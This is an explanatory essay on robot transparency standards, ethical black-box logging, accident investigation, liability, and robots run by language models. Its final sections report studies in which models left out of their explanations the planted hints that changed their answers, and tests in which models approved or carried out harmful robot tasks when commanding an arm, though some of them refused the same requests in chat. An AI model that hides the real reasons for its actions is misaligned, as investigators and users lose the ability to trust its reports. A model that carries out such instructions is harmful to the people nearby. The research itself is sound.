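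The levels partly address this by requiring explanations for users and logs for investigators. That doesn't help much with a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a huge number of learned numerical settings. An inspector can examine every setting and still not understand why the system behaved as it did. Winfield and colleagues ask whether such a system is transparent and leave the question open.

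Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which tools for explaining a machine-learning model made data scientists overconfident in the model. If specialists react this way, a frightened patient with a friendly robot may well do so too. This is a serious problem for the user levels, which are partly meant to help people trust a robot only as far as they should. A robot that moved up from level 2 to level 3 might become less safe to use. Winikoff and colleagues want explanations to include how confident the system is and how far the explanation applies, which might help. For example, the robot could add that it was only fairly sure it had seen a chair.

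Privacy is harder to protect when a system explains itself well. A friend might ask RoboTED why it changed the subject, and the true reason might be that the child who owns it had been crying about school. The bear could reveal less by refusing to answer, but it could not invent a harmless reason, because IEEE 7001 counts only honest information as transparency. Giving explanations only to parents would keep the child's secrets from her friends but reveal them to her parents. Privacy also depends on the medium, since everyone nearby can hear a robot that explains itself aloud on a hospital ward. A screen can be more discreet, but an alarm is better when everyone nearby has to react at once.

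Secrecy is also often the first defence against attackers. Winfield and colleagues want companies to be open about their protections, and cite the draft's example of a medical decision-support system. An automated or manual check verifies that the system encrypts patient data, in storage and in transit, and that only listed providers can see it. Telling patients this barely helps a thief, who would still need the encryption key. Publishing the source code of a toy with a camera would be riskier. The division into groups helps here because a manufacturer can show the code to a certifier without publishing it, although each additional reader could leak it.

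IEEE 7001 doesn't rank transparency against these other values. It refers designers to ethical risk assessment and established security standards. This is sensible because a toy and an ambulance need different balances, but it means the standard can't settle an argument between an engineer who wants a fuller log and a privacy officer who wants a shorter one.

### Do the levels measure transparency?

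The levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank transparency without measuring the distance between levels, so averaging them can mislead. Nobody can say, for example, how much user transparency would make up for a missing audit trail. RoboTED's highest levels average 1.8 and nextVac's planned robot averages 2.8, but two of the five points separating their totals come from the company records available to lawyers, and none come from what users can find out.

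Even the order of levels depends on what a scale's designers care about. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that explain themselves, uses a different scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 1, someone can access an explanation while the system is running. At level 2, the system recognises by itself that its behaviour needs explaining. Level 5 covers all behaviour, including hypothetical cases, for every relevant group of people. A robot that answers "why did you just do that?" on request meets level 3 for users under IEEE 7001, but would seem to reach only level 1 on this scale. The survey found no existing approach above level 2.

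Winikoff and colleagues' more damaging criticism concerns the published standard's own example, a medical diagnosis system. There, clinicians should have interactive information about how the system works and be able to ask "why?" and "what if?" But the example's assessment does not cover how the system derives its explanations or how anyone can know that they match the real reasons. It also omits contrastive questions, such as why the system recommended one drug instead of another.

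The standard partly addresses this by requiring honesty, since a "why" function that made up its reasons would fail in principle. But an assessor can't tell whether the reasons are made up just by pressing the button. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations in which the system behaves differently but gives an explanation that fits both. If a robot turns left in one corridor and right in another, and each time explains that the floor was wet, a wet floor can't be the whole reason. Another method is to generate explanations directly from the decision-making program or its log.

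They propose a scoresheet for explainability that covers how reliable a system's explanations are and what its developers have done to make them reliable. They applied it to six systems. ChatGPT answered many types of question, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. The explanations from a service robot that planned tasks such as serving coffee were reliable because they came straight from the planner. However, developers had to put them together by hand, so a test that only checked for a "why" function would favour ChatGPT.

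Their scoresheet is still mostly a checklist, and so far only they have used it. They also question the five groups, citing interviews in which people kept adopting the viewpoints of roles other than their own. For example, a woman who sets up her father's care robot can be a user one day and a bystander the next. If she finds him on the floor, she becomes an investigator of sorts and may need the robot's log as much as any official does.

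A system can have transparency features without its users understanding it, as an experiment in a mock hardware store illustrates. Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, studied the emotions of 146 people who asked a robot about drills, opened a customer account and bought mould remover. In one of the five conditions, the researchers tried to make the robot transparent by putting up explanation signs based on IEEE 7001. In every condition, a hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared list. This is common practice in such research, and nobody was assessing the robot for compliance. But an assessor could have confirmed that the signs were there while customers who had read them in full were still mistaken about who chose the robot's lines.

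Winfield and colleagues would reply that an assessor can establish whether a feature is present, and that an assessment is worth having even if it mainly exposes gaps, especially in systems that learn. They are right that a list of missing features is more useful than a general promise to be transparent. But the levels record only whether a company has provided the means to understand its robot. To test whether people do understand it, an assessor could give new users the manual or the "why" function, ask them to predict what the robot will do next, and count the correct answers. This would take more work than checking that a feature exists, and the result would depend on who took part. But the standard's own definition calls for information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder", and it is hard to see how else to test that.

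## How can investigators learn why a robot caused harm, and who answers for it?

After an accident, investigators can reconstruct what a robot did from the data it stored and what witnesses remember. Either source can be misleading on its own. Even with a good reconstruction, who has to pay depends on the law and on who can get the data.

### A flight recorder for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They considered it critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wanted the law to require one in all robots and some AI systems.

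The idea of fitting robots with data recorders comes from transport. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). A care robot probably needs a recording length closer to an aircraft's, because people may not notice a failure until the next day.

The draft open standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 specifies the data for social robots, which work close to people. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. Another gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are operational entries, which can include:

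- the position that the control system demanded of each motor, and its actual position
- readings from touch, infrared, tilt and temperature sensors
- camera stills and sound clips
- commands to the robot and its replies
- decisions, each with a code and, if available, a reason
- battery level and wifi connection

The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera stills no more than once every ten seconds. The robot logs each command when it receives it. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. In the draft's example a still takes up 307,200 bytes, so one every ten seconds would take up about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or twice that in the text format the draft prescribes.

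Almost every field in an operational entry is optional. The draft requires little beyond the date, the time, the entry's size and a checksum, so a manufacturer could comply with a log that records nothing about what the robot did. Some flexibility makes sense, since a robot without a camera has no images to store, but the draft could have required each field for robots that have the relevant part.

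The log's protection is also weak. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, which keeps the recorder from interfering with the robot. The checksum, a short code calculated from the entry, reveals accidental damage. It does not stop someone from changing an entry and calculating a new checksum, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method. The draft calls for a 64-bit checksum but provides only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits. The draft was a first version for comment and did not cover the design of a physical recorder.

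*AUDITA* (2026) presents a successor for systems in which several autonomous agents act for different parties. The successor records events and attributes responsibility, and it certifies the log using a ledger, the kind of shared record behind cryptocurrencies. Certification would make later tampering easier to detect, but it can't correct a faulty sensor reading.

### A log for a robot that misses a fall

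A 2020 paper by Winfield, Winkle and their co-authors centres on Rose, a fictional woman who lives in a retirement complex with an assistance robot. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. The robot should have called for help but didn't, and the paramedics see it wandering around.

The following log is invented. It uses fields from the 2022 draft, follows the story in the 2020 paper, and leaves the decision codes to the manufacturer, as the draft allows.

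| Time | Entry | What an investigator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 13:41:07 | Command: "Turn off the television" | Rose was probably still well |
| 13:58:04 | Wifi: not connected. Decision 0031: home hub not responding | The robot had lost the data from the flat's fall sensors |
| 13:58:06 | Reply: "Please help me reconnect" | It told Rose about the fault and did not alert an engineer |
| 14:10:20 | Camera still: almost uniformly grey | Its own camera was of little use |
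| 14:10:22 | Both wheels turning. Decision 0012: patrol | It was moving normally and had not reacted to a fall |
| 14:10:24–15:31:10 | Movement entries every two seconds, with no decision about a fall | The recorder was working, but the robot never registered that Rose was on the floor |
| 15:31:12 | Sound clip: a woman calls Rose's name | The neighbour had arrived |

The log shows only that the fall happened between 13:41 and 15:31. It doesn't give the robot's position. The 2020 paper proposed that recorders store the position, but the 2022 draft has no field for it, so a manufacturer would have to record it in one of the fields reserved for its own data. Otherwise an investigator would have to estimate the position from the wheel movements.

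Investigators learn most of the causes from interviews. In Winfield and colleagues' version of the investigation, the log shows that the camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and the cleaner explains that she regularly wiped the whole robot with disinfectant, as the complex required. Rose says she had climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard. She had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because its signal reached the robot through the same broken connection.

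The investigators organise these facts using why-because analysis, which builds a graph of causes backwards from the accident. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph can include events that should have happened but didn't, such as the missing alarm. In Rose's case, the analysis treats her fall and the missing alarm as separate accidents. The robot had nothing to do with the fall, but several failures together prevented it from raising the alarm.

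This makes the recommendations more useful than a verdict that the robot was faulty. The first is to add a backup connection over the mobile phone network. The robot should also report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose, who probably didn't understand the message. The last recommendation is to tell the cleaner not to use disinfectant, which would protect the sensors but would still have left the robot unable to call anyone.

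### Staging accidents to test the method

RoboTIPS, a British research project led by Winfield's and Jirotka's universities, staged accidents to test the recorder with real investigators. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, held in Bristol in April 2022. Five colleagues played the victim, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and house manager, alongside Pepper, a humanoid robot. Only the colleague playing the victim knew the whole plot. Two colleagues from Oxford then inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed everyone.

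According to RoboTIPS, the investigators in the pilot correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, and so did two other investigators when the team repeated the exercise in July. Winfield withheld the pilot's detailed findings to avoid spoiling the repeat.

In June 2023 the project investigated psychological harm to a girl who had become addicted to her robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour, adding to her distress. For ethical reasons nobody acted out the harm itself, but investigators used testimony and the dog's log to find the cause.

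The fullest account is of a powered exoskeleton accident staged in February 2024, which Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) devised and describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and carries on working alone. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

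The recorder took 12 readings a second, covering muscle signals and the resulting decisions for both arms, and the position, torque and temperature of both elbows. A real fault on the day stopped it from recording the muscle signals.

| Question | What the log showed | What interviews added | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement by the exoskeleton at the time, but no muscle data | They had argued and made physical contact; each blamed the other | Low |
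| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Every reading dropped to zero, indicating a loss of power | Paul could not raise his hands to protect his face; he was working without a supervisor | High |

The organisers had deliberately cut the power, but the manager thought Paul was too upset to control the exoskeleton and had probably made a wrong movement. Without a log, that could easily have become the official explanation. The 2020 paper cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure that was not entirely under their control.

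Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous" evidence of this, but later recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to remove an ambiguity, because a broken recorder could also produce only zeros. The recommendation is right. The investigators reached the correct answer, but they relied partly on Paul's account of a device that stopped responding.

The investigators also found the log hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or replay it. Afterwards they thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, though they saw a risk that persuasive but incomplete data would bias them. Their experience is more informative than their success rate, because the scenarios had known answers, the investigations lasted a day, and the lead investigator in 2024, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework, although he didn't know the scenario's plot beforehand.

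Human memory also has gaps. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) asked 22 people to play Rose's neighbour in an illustrated online scenario and then describe what had happened. Although the interview followed immediately, several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved towards them, even when the interviewer asked. Some may not have been concentrating, since they were looking at drawings on a screen. A real neighbour would have been more involved but also more frightened.

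Some robots can now also use AI to describe their own behaviour and that of people around them, as Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues discuss. Investigators would need to check these descriptions against the log, as they would check Rose's account.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

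Cruise had video of the whole event. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) describes a video call the next morning between Cruise employees and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The employees left the dragging out of their spoken summary. They tried to show the video, but technical problems prevented that part from playing.

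According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise gave the agency a copy of the full video the same day, before it filed its first written report. That report had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it omitted the dragging, as did a second report on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November.

Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and had to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false record to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and accept three years of conditions under which prosecutors could revive the charge. California's motor vehicle department revoked its licence for driverless taxis, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

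Cruise gave NHTSA the footage within a day but withheld an accurate account of it. Regulators who receive many crash reports rely on the written description to decide which recordings to examine. The video later made the omission provable, but a company that had kept the video back would have been harder to catch. Both federal penalties punished false or incomplete reporting, and neither settled who was responsible for the woman's injuries.

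In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving a car with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The jury assigned the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla had said that it could not find key data from the crash, and the plaintiffs got the data only by suing and having an expert recover it from the car's computer.

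### What the new logging standards would require

Two standards in development cover logging by AI systems in general. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that by June the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had become a final draft and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry. The international standard sets out common technical requirements and a model for organising information about events. The European one connects these to the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems record events automatically. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date.

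The European draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN, 2026) requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and supervise it in use. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must meet extra requirements.

The ethical black box records a fixed list of readings, but neither standard prescribes one. Under the European draft, the provider identifies hazardous situations, decides how closely the system's functioning must be traceable, and selects events to log accordingly. It must review the selection over time and, if a possible harm is irreversible, keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This rule suits Rose's robot better than overwriting the oldest data whenever the memory is full,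 because a patient's lasting injury may become clear only after months.

The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur. A missed alarm would qualify, but a robot can log one only if it detects that an alarm was due, and Rose's robot didn't detect her fall. It could still check for a signal from the home hub every few seconds and record each one that failed to arrive, but its designer would have to plan for this beforehand.

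CEN's draft explains traceability under the AI Act as having logs that let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An accident investigator needs more than that, since Rose's robot might have run the approved software for its intended purpose all afternoon and still failed because its designers had made every alarm depend on one connection.

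### Learning from an accident or assigning blame

Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from legal ones. According to the 2020 paper, investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, so that pilots and engineers can speak openly without fear of punishment or a lawsuit.

*AUDITA* proposes that the same certified data should support both a blame-free analysis and the account of "who-and-how-much" that courts and insurers want. This seems reasonable for sensor data, which will be the same whoever reads them later. But the cleaner might well not mention the disinfectant if she expected to lose her job. A sensible rule would protect interviews but let courts use the log. However, manufacturers decide what to record, and a company that expects a log to help its opponents has a reason to record less.

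Britain has no agency to investigate accidents with robots in private homes, so families depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. For care homes, Winfield and colleagues doubt that either the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator has the expertise. They propose that an independent investigator lead a team of independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. Including the manufacturer is awkward but hard to avoid while only its engineers can interpret the log.

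### Who has to pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Both make manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even when the manufacturer was not at fault. The new directive explicitly defines software as a product. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to a child whose robot dog made her psychologically ill.

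Suppose Rose lived in Austria, and her robot was new and ran on an AI model from another company. The table shows how responsibility might be divided.

| Party | What might have gone wrong | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model fails to recognise a person lying on the floor | Liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective and made the robot defective |
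| Robot maker | Every alarm depends on one connection | Liable for a defective robot, including defects caused by components it built in |
| Operator (the retirement complex) | Staff damage the sensors with disinfectant, and nobody repairs the connection | Normally outside the directive, but possibly liable under national law on negligence or contract; treated as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot |
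| User (Rose) | She forgets her bracelet and climbs on a chair | A court may reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage |

If both the developer and the robot maker are liable, Rose can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost between themselves. The robot maker also can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the cleaner. This helps an injured person, who can't find out whether a fault lay in the model or in the code around it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds such a model into its product remains liable for the robot.

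The robot didn't make Rose fall, so she could claim only for the additional harm from lying on the floor without help. She would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A doctor might be able to say how much an hour and a half on the floor had worsened her injury, but only if somebody could establish when she fell.

The rules on evidence are meant to help with this. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would have helped the investigators who struggled with the exoskeleton's data. If the company doesn't comply,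 the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

This gives companies a much stronger reason to hand over a log than fear of a bad reputation. But the rule applies only to evidence the company has, and a recorder that follows the 2022 draft keeps overwriting old entries after an accident. If Rose's robot stores 24 hours of data and keeps patrolling while she is in hospital, the record of her fall will be gone by the following afternoon, long before she finds a lawyer. She may still have a case without the log, because a court can presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A simpler remedy would be a button that lets a paramedic or neighbour stop the overwriting.

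## What changes when a language model runs the robot?

After an accident, investigators learn the most from a robot's log when the robot follows a program that engineers can also read. A robot that runs on a large language model has no readable program for its speech, and sometimes none for its movements. How much an inspector can see depends on which parts of the robot the model controls.

### Talking, planning and moving

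In the simplest design, the model is used only for conversation. Software turns a person's speech into text, the model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. An ordinary program controls the motors, and the model can't send it commands. Engineers can inspect that program line by line, and a transcript records everything the model contributed. The model itself remains opaque, like any deep neural network. Its mistakes can't make the robot hit a wall, but a wrong answer about medication can still harm the person who asked.

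In a planning robot, the model chooses from a fixed list of skills that engineers have programmed and tested. In an example from *The Future of Intelligent Healthcare* (Pashangpour and Nejat, 2024), the model receives the robot's current state, the user's request and a list of actions such as moving to a location, grasping an object and scanning. It then writes a plan using those actions.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes SayCan, an early planning method that scores each skill by multiplying the language model's probability that the skill suits the instruction by the probability that the robot can complete it from its present state. If someone asks for an apple, "find an apple" might score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "place the apple" 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the robot looks for an apple. An inspector can see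 the list of skills, the scores and the choice, but not why the model produced 0.6. Other planners write the next command or a short program, which leaves readable commands but no scores for the alternatives.

A model can also produce the movements directly. Vision-language-action models, which developers train on robot demonstrations, turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models also used camera images to command gripper positions or joint angles. With no named skills between the instruction and the motors, a log might record that a wrist turned 12 degrees but not whether the robot was reaching for the cup or the kettle behind it. Some of these models write a plan before they move, but the movement can differ from the plan.

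The planning design gives engineers a simple safeguard, because a robot with no skill for climbing stairs won't climb them, whatever the model writes. A robot whose model controls the joints needs a separate program to limit its speed, force and reach.

### RoboTED rebuilt

The following assessment is invented. It applies the draft levels of IEEE 7001 to a version of RoboTED, the imaginary talking bear, that runs on another company's cloud-based large language model. The model writes everything the bear says and chooses among fixed skills such as crawling, hugging and singing. The levels for the original bear come from Winfield and colleagues.

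| Group | Original bear | Rebuilt bear | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 in part; 3 and 4 as features | The manual can't cover every wording; the bear answers "why" and "what if" questions, truthfully or not |
| Public | 1 | 1 | A fixed recording has to make the announcement, because the model's wording varies |
| Certifiers | 2 | 2, for the tested version only | The supplier can change the model afterwards |
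| Investigators | 2 | 2 | The old log still qualifies, but it omits most of what went into the model |
| Lawyers | 2 | Below 2 until the maker repeats the ethical risk assessment | The old assessment describes a different bear |

Nobody can write a complete level 1 manual for users of the rebuilt bear. "Come here" and "come here, I'm scared" may lead to different actions, and even the same words can lead to different actions, because these models usually choose their output partly at random. The maker could instead list the limits that hold whatever the model outputs, such as the complete set of skills and the bear's top speed. Parents would probably find that list more useful than a complete manual. At this level, the published standard calls for general information on how the system works, which the maker can supply more easily.

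A maker can now add a "why did you just do that?" function with very little work, just by passing the question to the model. An assessor could then record level 3 for that function, and level 4 if the robot also answers "what would you do if I fell?", without knowing whether either answer was true.

The public loses some privacy. A visiting friend's voice may now go to the model's supplier as well as the bear's maker, so the maker can't publish what happens to the recording unless the supplier discloses it.

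A language model makes a robot harder to certify because its output can vary randomly and its supplier may update it after testing. Because of the randomness, one successful test proves little. Even if a certifier repeats a test ten times without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the result holds only for the situation tested. If the supplier then updates the model, the results apply only to the old version. The robot's maker might secure a fixed version by contract, but only for as long as the supplier keeps it running. A certificate could name the model version and lapse when it changes, although a small toy company might not be able to afford to repeat every test.

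Higher certifier levels may also require details of the training data. *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the largest suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, do not reveal exactly what data they used. A toy maker that uses one of these suppliers' models therefore can't disclose the full details.

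Investigators get the least help from the formal level. The old log is enough for level 2, but it won't let anyone reconstruct what the model did. For that, the bear would also have to record:

- the full text and images sent to the model, including the maker's standing instructions and the earlier conversation
- the model's name and version, and the date
- the settings that control randomness
- the raw output, and the skill that the bear then carried out
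- any output that a safety filter changed or blocked

Such a log is far more intrusive than the old one. An entry about a single hug may contain everything the child has said since breakfast, because the model needs the earlier conversation as context for processing the latest remark. Encryption and a short storage period would help protect the copy in the bear, but the maker can't delete the supplier's copy. Matuszek and colleagues suggest asking the supplier for a service that retains no data, or using a different model that doesn't pose the risk. Running a smaller model inside the bear would also prevent the supplier from changing it overnight.

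From a lawyer's point of view, the maker has to repeat the ethical risk assessment, because a robot bear that improvises its replies poses hazards that one limited to prepared phrases does not. Audit trails, which the draft places at level 4, would cover the maker's decisions but not the model supplier's, unless the contract extends them to the supplier.

### Does the explanation give the real reason?

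A faithful explanation states the factors that produced the behaviour, not just plausible ones. Researchers have no independent record of those factors, so they introduce one themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether two models disclose what influenced their answers. Young (2026) summarises and extends the experiment in *Lie to Me*. The models answered multiple-choice questions containing one of six kinds of hint towards a particular answer. One kind appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, for example, and another offered information it should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time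 and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence of honesty.

Those two models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released around the start of 2026. Over 41,832 runs on 498 questions, the rate at which models acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, doing so only 35.5% of the time. This is worrying for companion robots, which accumulate a long history of earlier answers. The study did not cover the closed models of 2026, which many robot makers would rent.

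A user normally sees only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined the two separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case. None of its 819 answers contained such a word, although 93% of its reasoning texts did.

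The 55.4% may be too high. Young counted keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can turn up by chance in a reasoning text thousands of words long, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. Results also differ between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% with Chen and colleagues but 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which used different cues. Comparing models within Chua and Evans's study is more informative than either figure. DeepSeek's model without reasoning training described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, so models that reason before answering do seem more open about their reasons. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found some unfaithful reasoning even in these models, on ordinary questions with no planted hints.

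Answering exam questions is very different from controlling a robot, and there is less evidence on robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out that developers have mostly trained robot models to write reasoning that improves performance, rather than reasoning that reflects what produces the action. Researchers who considered faithfulness typically checked only whether the movement broadly agreed with the text. A robot could pass that check by sensibly describing a movement it would have made anyway.

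*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a better test. The researchers cut the robot's written reasoning short after each step and made the model produce a movement immediately. If that movement hardly differs from the one that follows the full text, the missing steps probably had little effect on the movement. They also tried a faster version in which the model doesn't wait for new reasoning before it acts. Its movements generally depended less on the text, probably because the text lagged behind events. Speeding up a robot this way may therefore make its explanations less faithful.

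Designers can avoid part of the problem by not asking the model for its reasons. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) builds explanations from the beliefs and intentions that the control program uses. If the robot unexpectedly drives to the dishwasher, it can report that the dishwasher door is closed and that it intends to open it. Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, keep such facts in a logical knowledge base and use a language model only to put them into natural sentences. The rebuilt RoboTED could similarly report, truthfully, that it heard "come here" and that the model then selected the crawling skill, but it couldn't report why the model selected crawling over singing, because nothing in the program records that.

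Users may not notice when an explanation of a robot's behaviour is only an outside guess. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model explained another system's behaviour after seeing only what that system had observed and done. Laypeople found these explanations as helpful as a human expert's for predicting the system's next action. That may be most of what matters to a parent, but an investigator needs to know the actual cause, and even a good outside guess can be wrong about it.

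### What a log of reasons can prove

The draft's level 4 for investigators, which requires logged reasons, is hard to reach with a conventional robot. A language model seems to make it easy, since it can write a reason next to every decision. An assessor could confirm that each reason was logged, but given the results on hints, the reason might leave out the factor that mattered.

It is better to log the chain of thought than an answer given afterwards, because the chain of thought exists before the action and mentions hints far more often. But suppliers don't always return it to the customer. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people spot dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. This argument is persuasive for monitoring, where a false alarm does little harm, but less so in court, where one side will present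 the text as a confession. A careful log would label it as text the model produced before acting, and let investigators decide whether it gives the reason for the action.

Investigators can look for the reason by experiment if the log holds the complete input and the model version. Suppose the bear crawled towards the stairs after a girl asked where Grandma was, and its written reason was that Grandma was upstairs. Investigators could send the same input to the same model 100 times, then another 100 times without a remark from earlier in the day about a game on the landing. If the bear chose to crawl in 60 of the first 100 runs and in 5 of the second, the remark about the game affected its choice, even though its written reason didn't mention the game. Investigators who use why-because analysis ask the same question about every link in a chain of causes, which is whether the effect would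 have happened without the cause. The experiment is possible only while the supplier still runs that version, which is a good reason for a contract to require that old versions stay available after an accident.

### Discriminatory and dangerous instructions

A robot may also carry out an instruction it should have refused. Azeem and colleagues ran two experiments on this, both without a physical robot.

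The discrimination tests used short prompts in which a robot had to choose an option about a person, such as how much to trust a workmate or whom to rescue first. They varied the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B gave each option. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. Mistral chose disgust as the robot's facial expression on meeting an Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish person, and rated Palestinian and Muslim people as high security risks. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" person but not for a Romani one, so its answer depended on which word was used for the same group.

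The prompts forced the models to judge people by labels, and the researchers themselves call some of the tasks inherently problematic. A robot that converses and sees can pick up facts such as a person's religion, so these can reach the model even though a sensible designer wouldn't supply them.

To test safety, the team asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to fill in a table rating whether tasks were acceptable and whether they were feasible. The tasks included 31 harmful ones, such as theft and blackmail. The chatbot running Llama 2 rated 10 harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 rated 8, Google's Gemini 3, and Microsoft's Copilot 1. All four rated taking away a disabled person's mobility aid as acceptable. The team considered a system unsafe if it failed even once, so all four failed.

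The researchers also counted it as a failure when a model rated a harmful task feasible. That seems wrong, since stealing a purse is feasible for a robot with arms, and a model that recognises this hasn't agreed to do it. In one version of the test, the table had no column for objecting. The acceptability ratings are better evidence, though they show what the models would approve, not what they would do.

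All these models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models with 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and on average they complied with 54.4%. The study suggests that models may refuse less when they have to answer in the rigid command formats robots need.

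Sun and colleagues tested this idea more directly by changing only what the model controlled. They gave seven models from 2026 five risky tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, 25% when asked to write a program for the robot, and 18–19% when they controlled a simulated arm directly. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they commanded the gripper's position. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the physical robot.

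Missing information explains only part of this. Giving the simulated robot a list of the objects on the table made no difference to the overall rate. But on the real robot, models often misidentified objects. In 174 runs where they complied with the burner instruction, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

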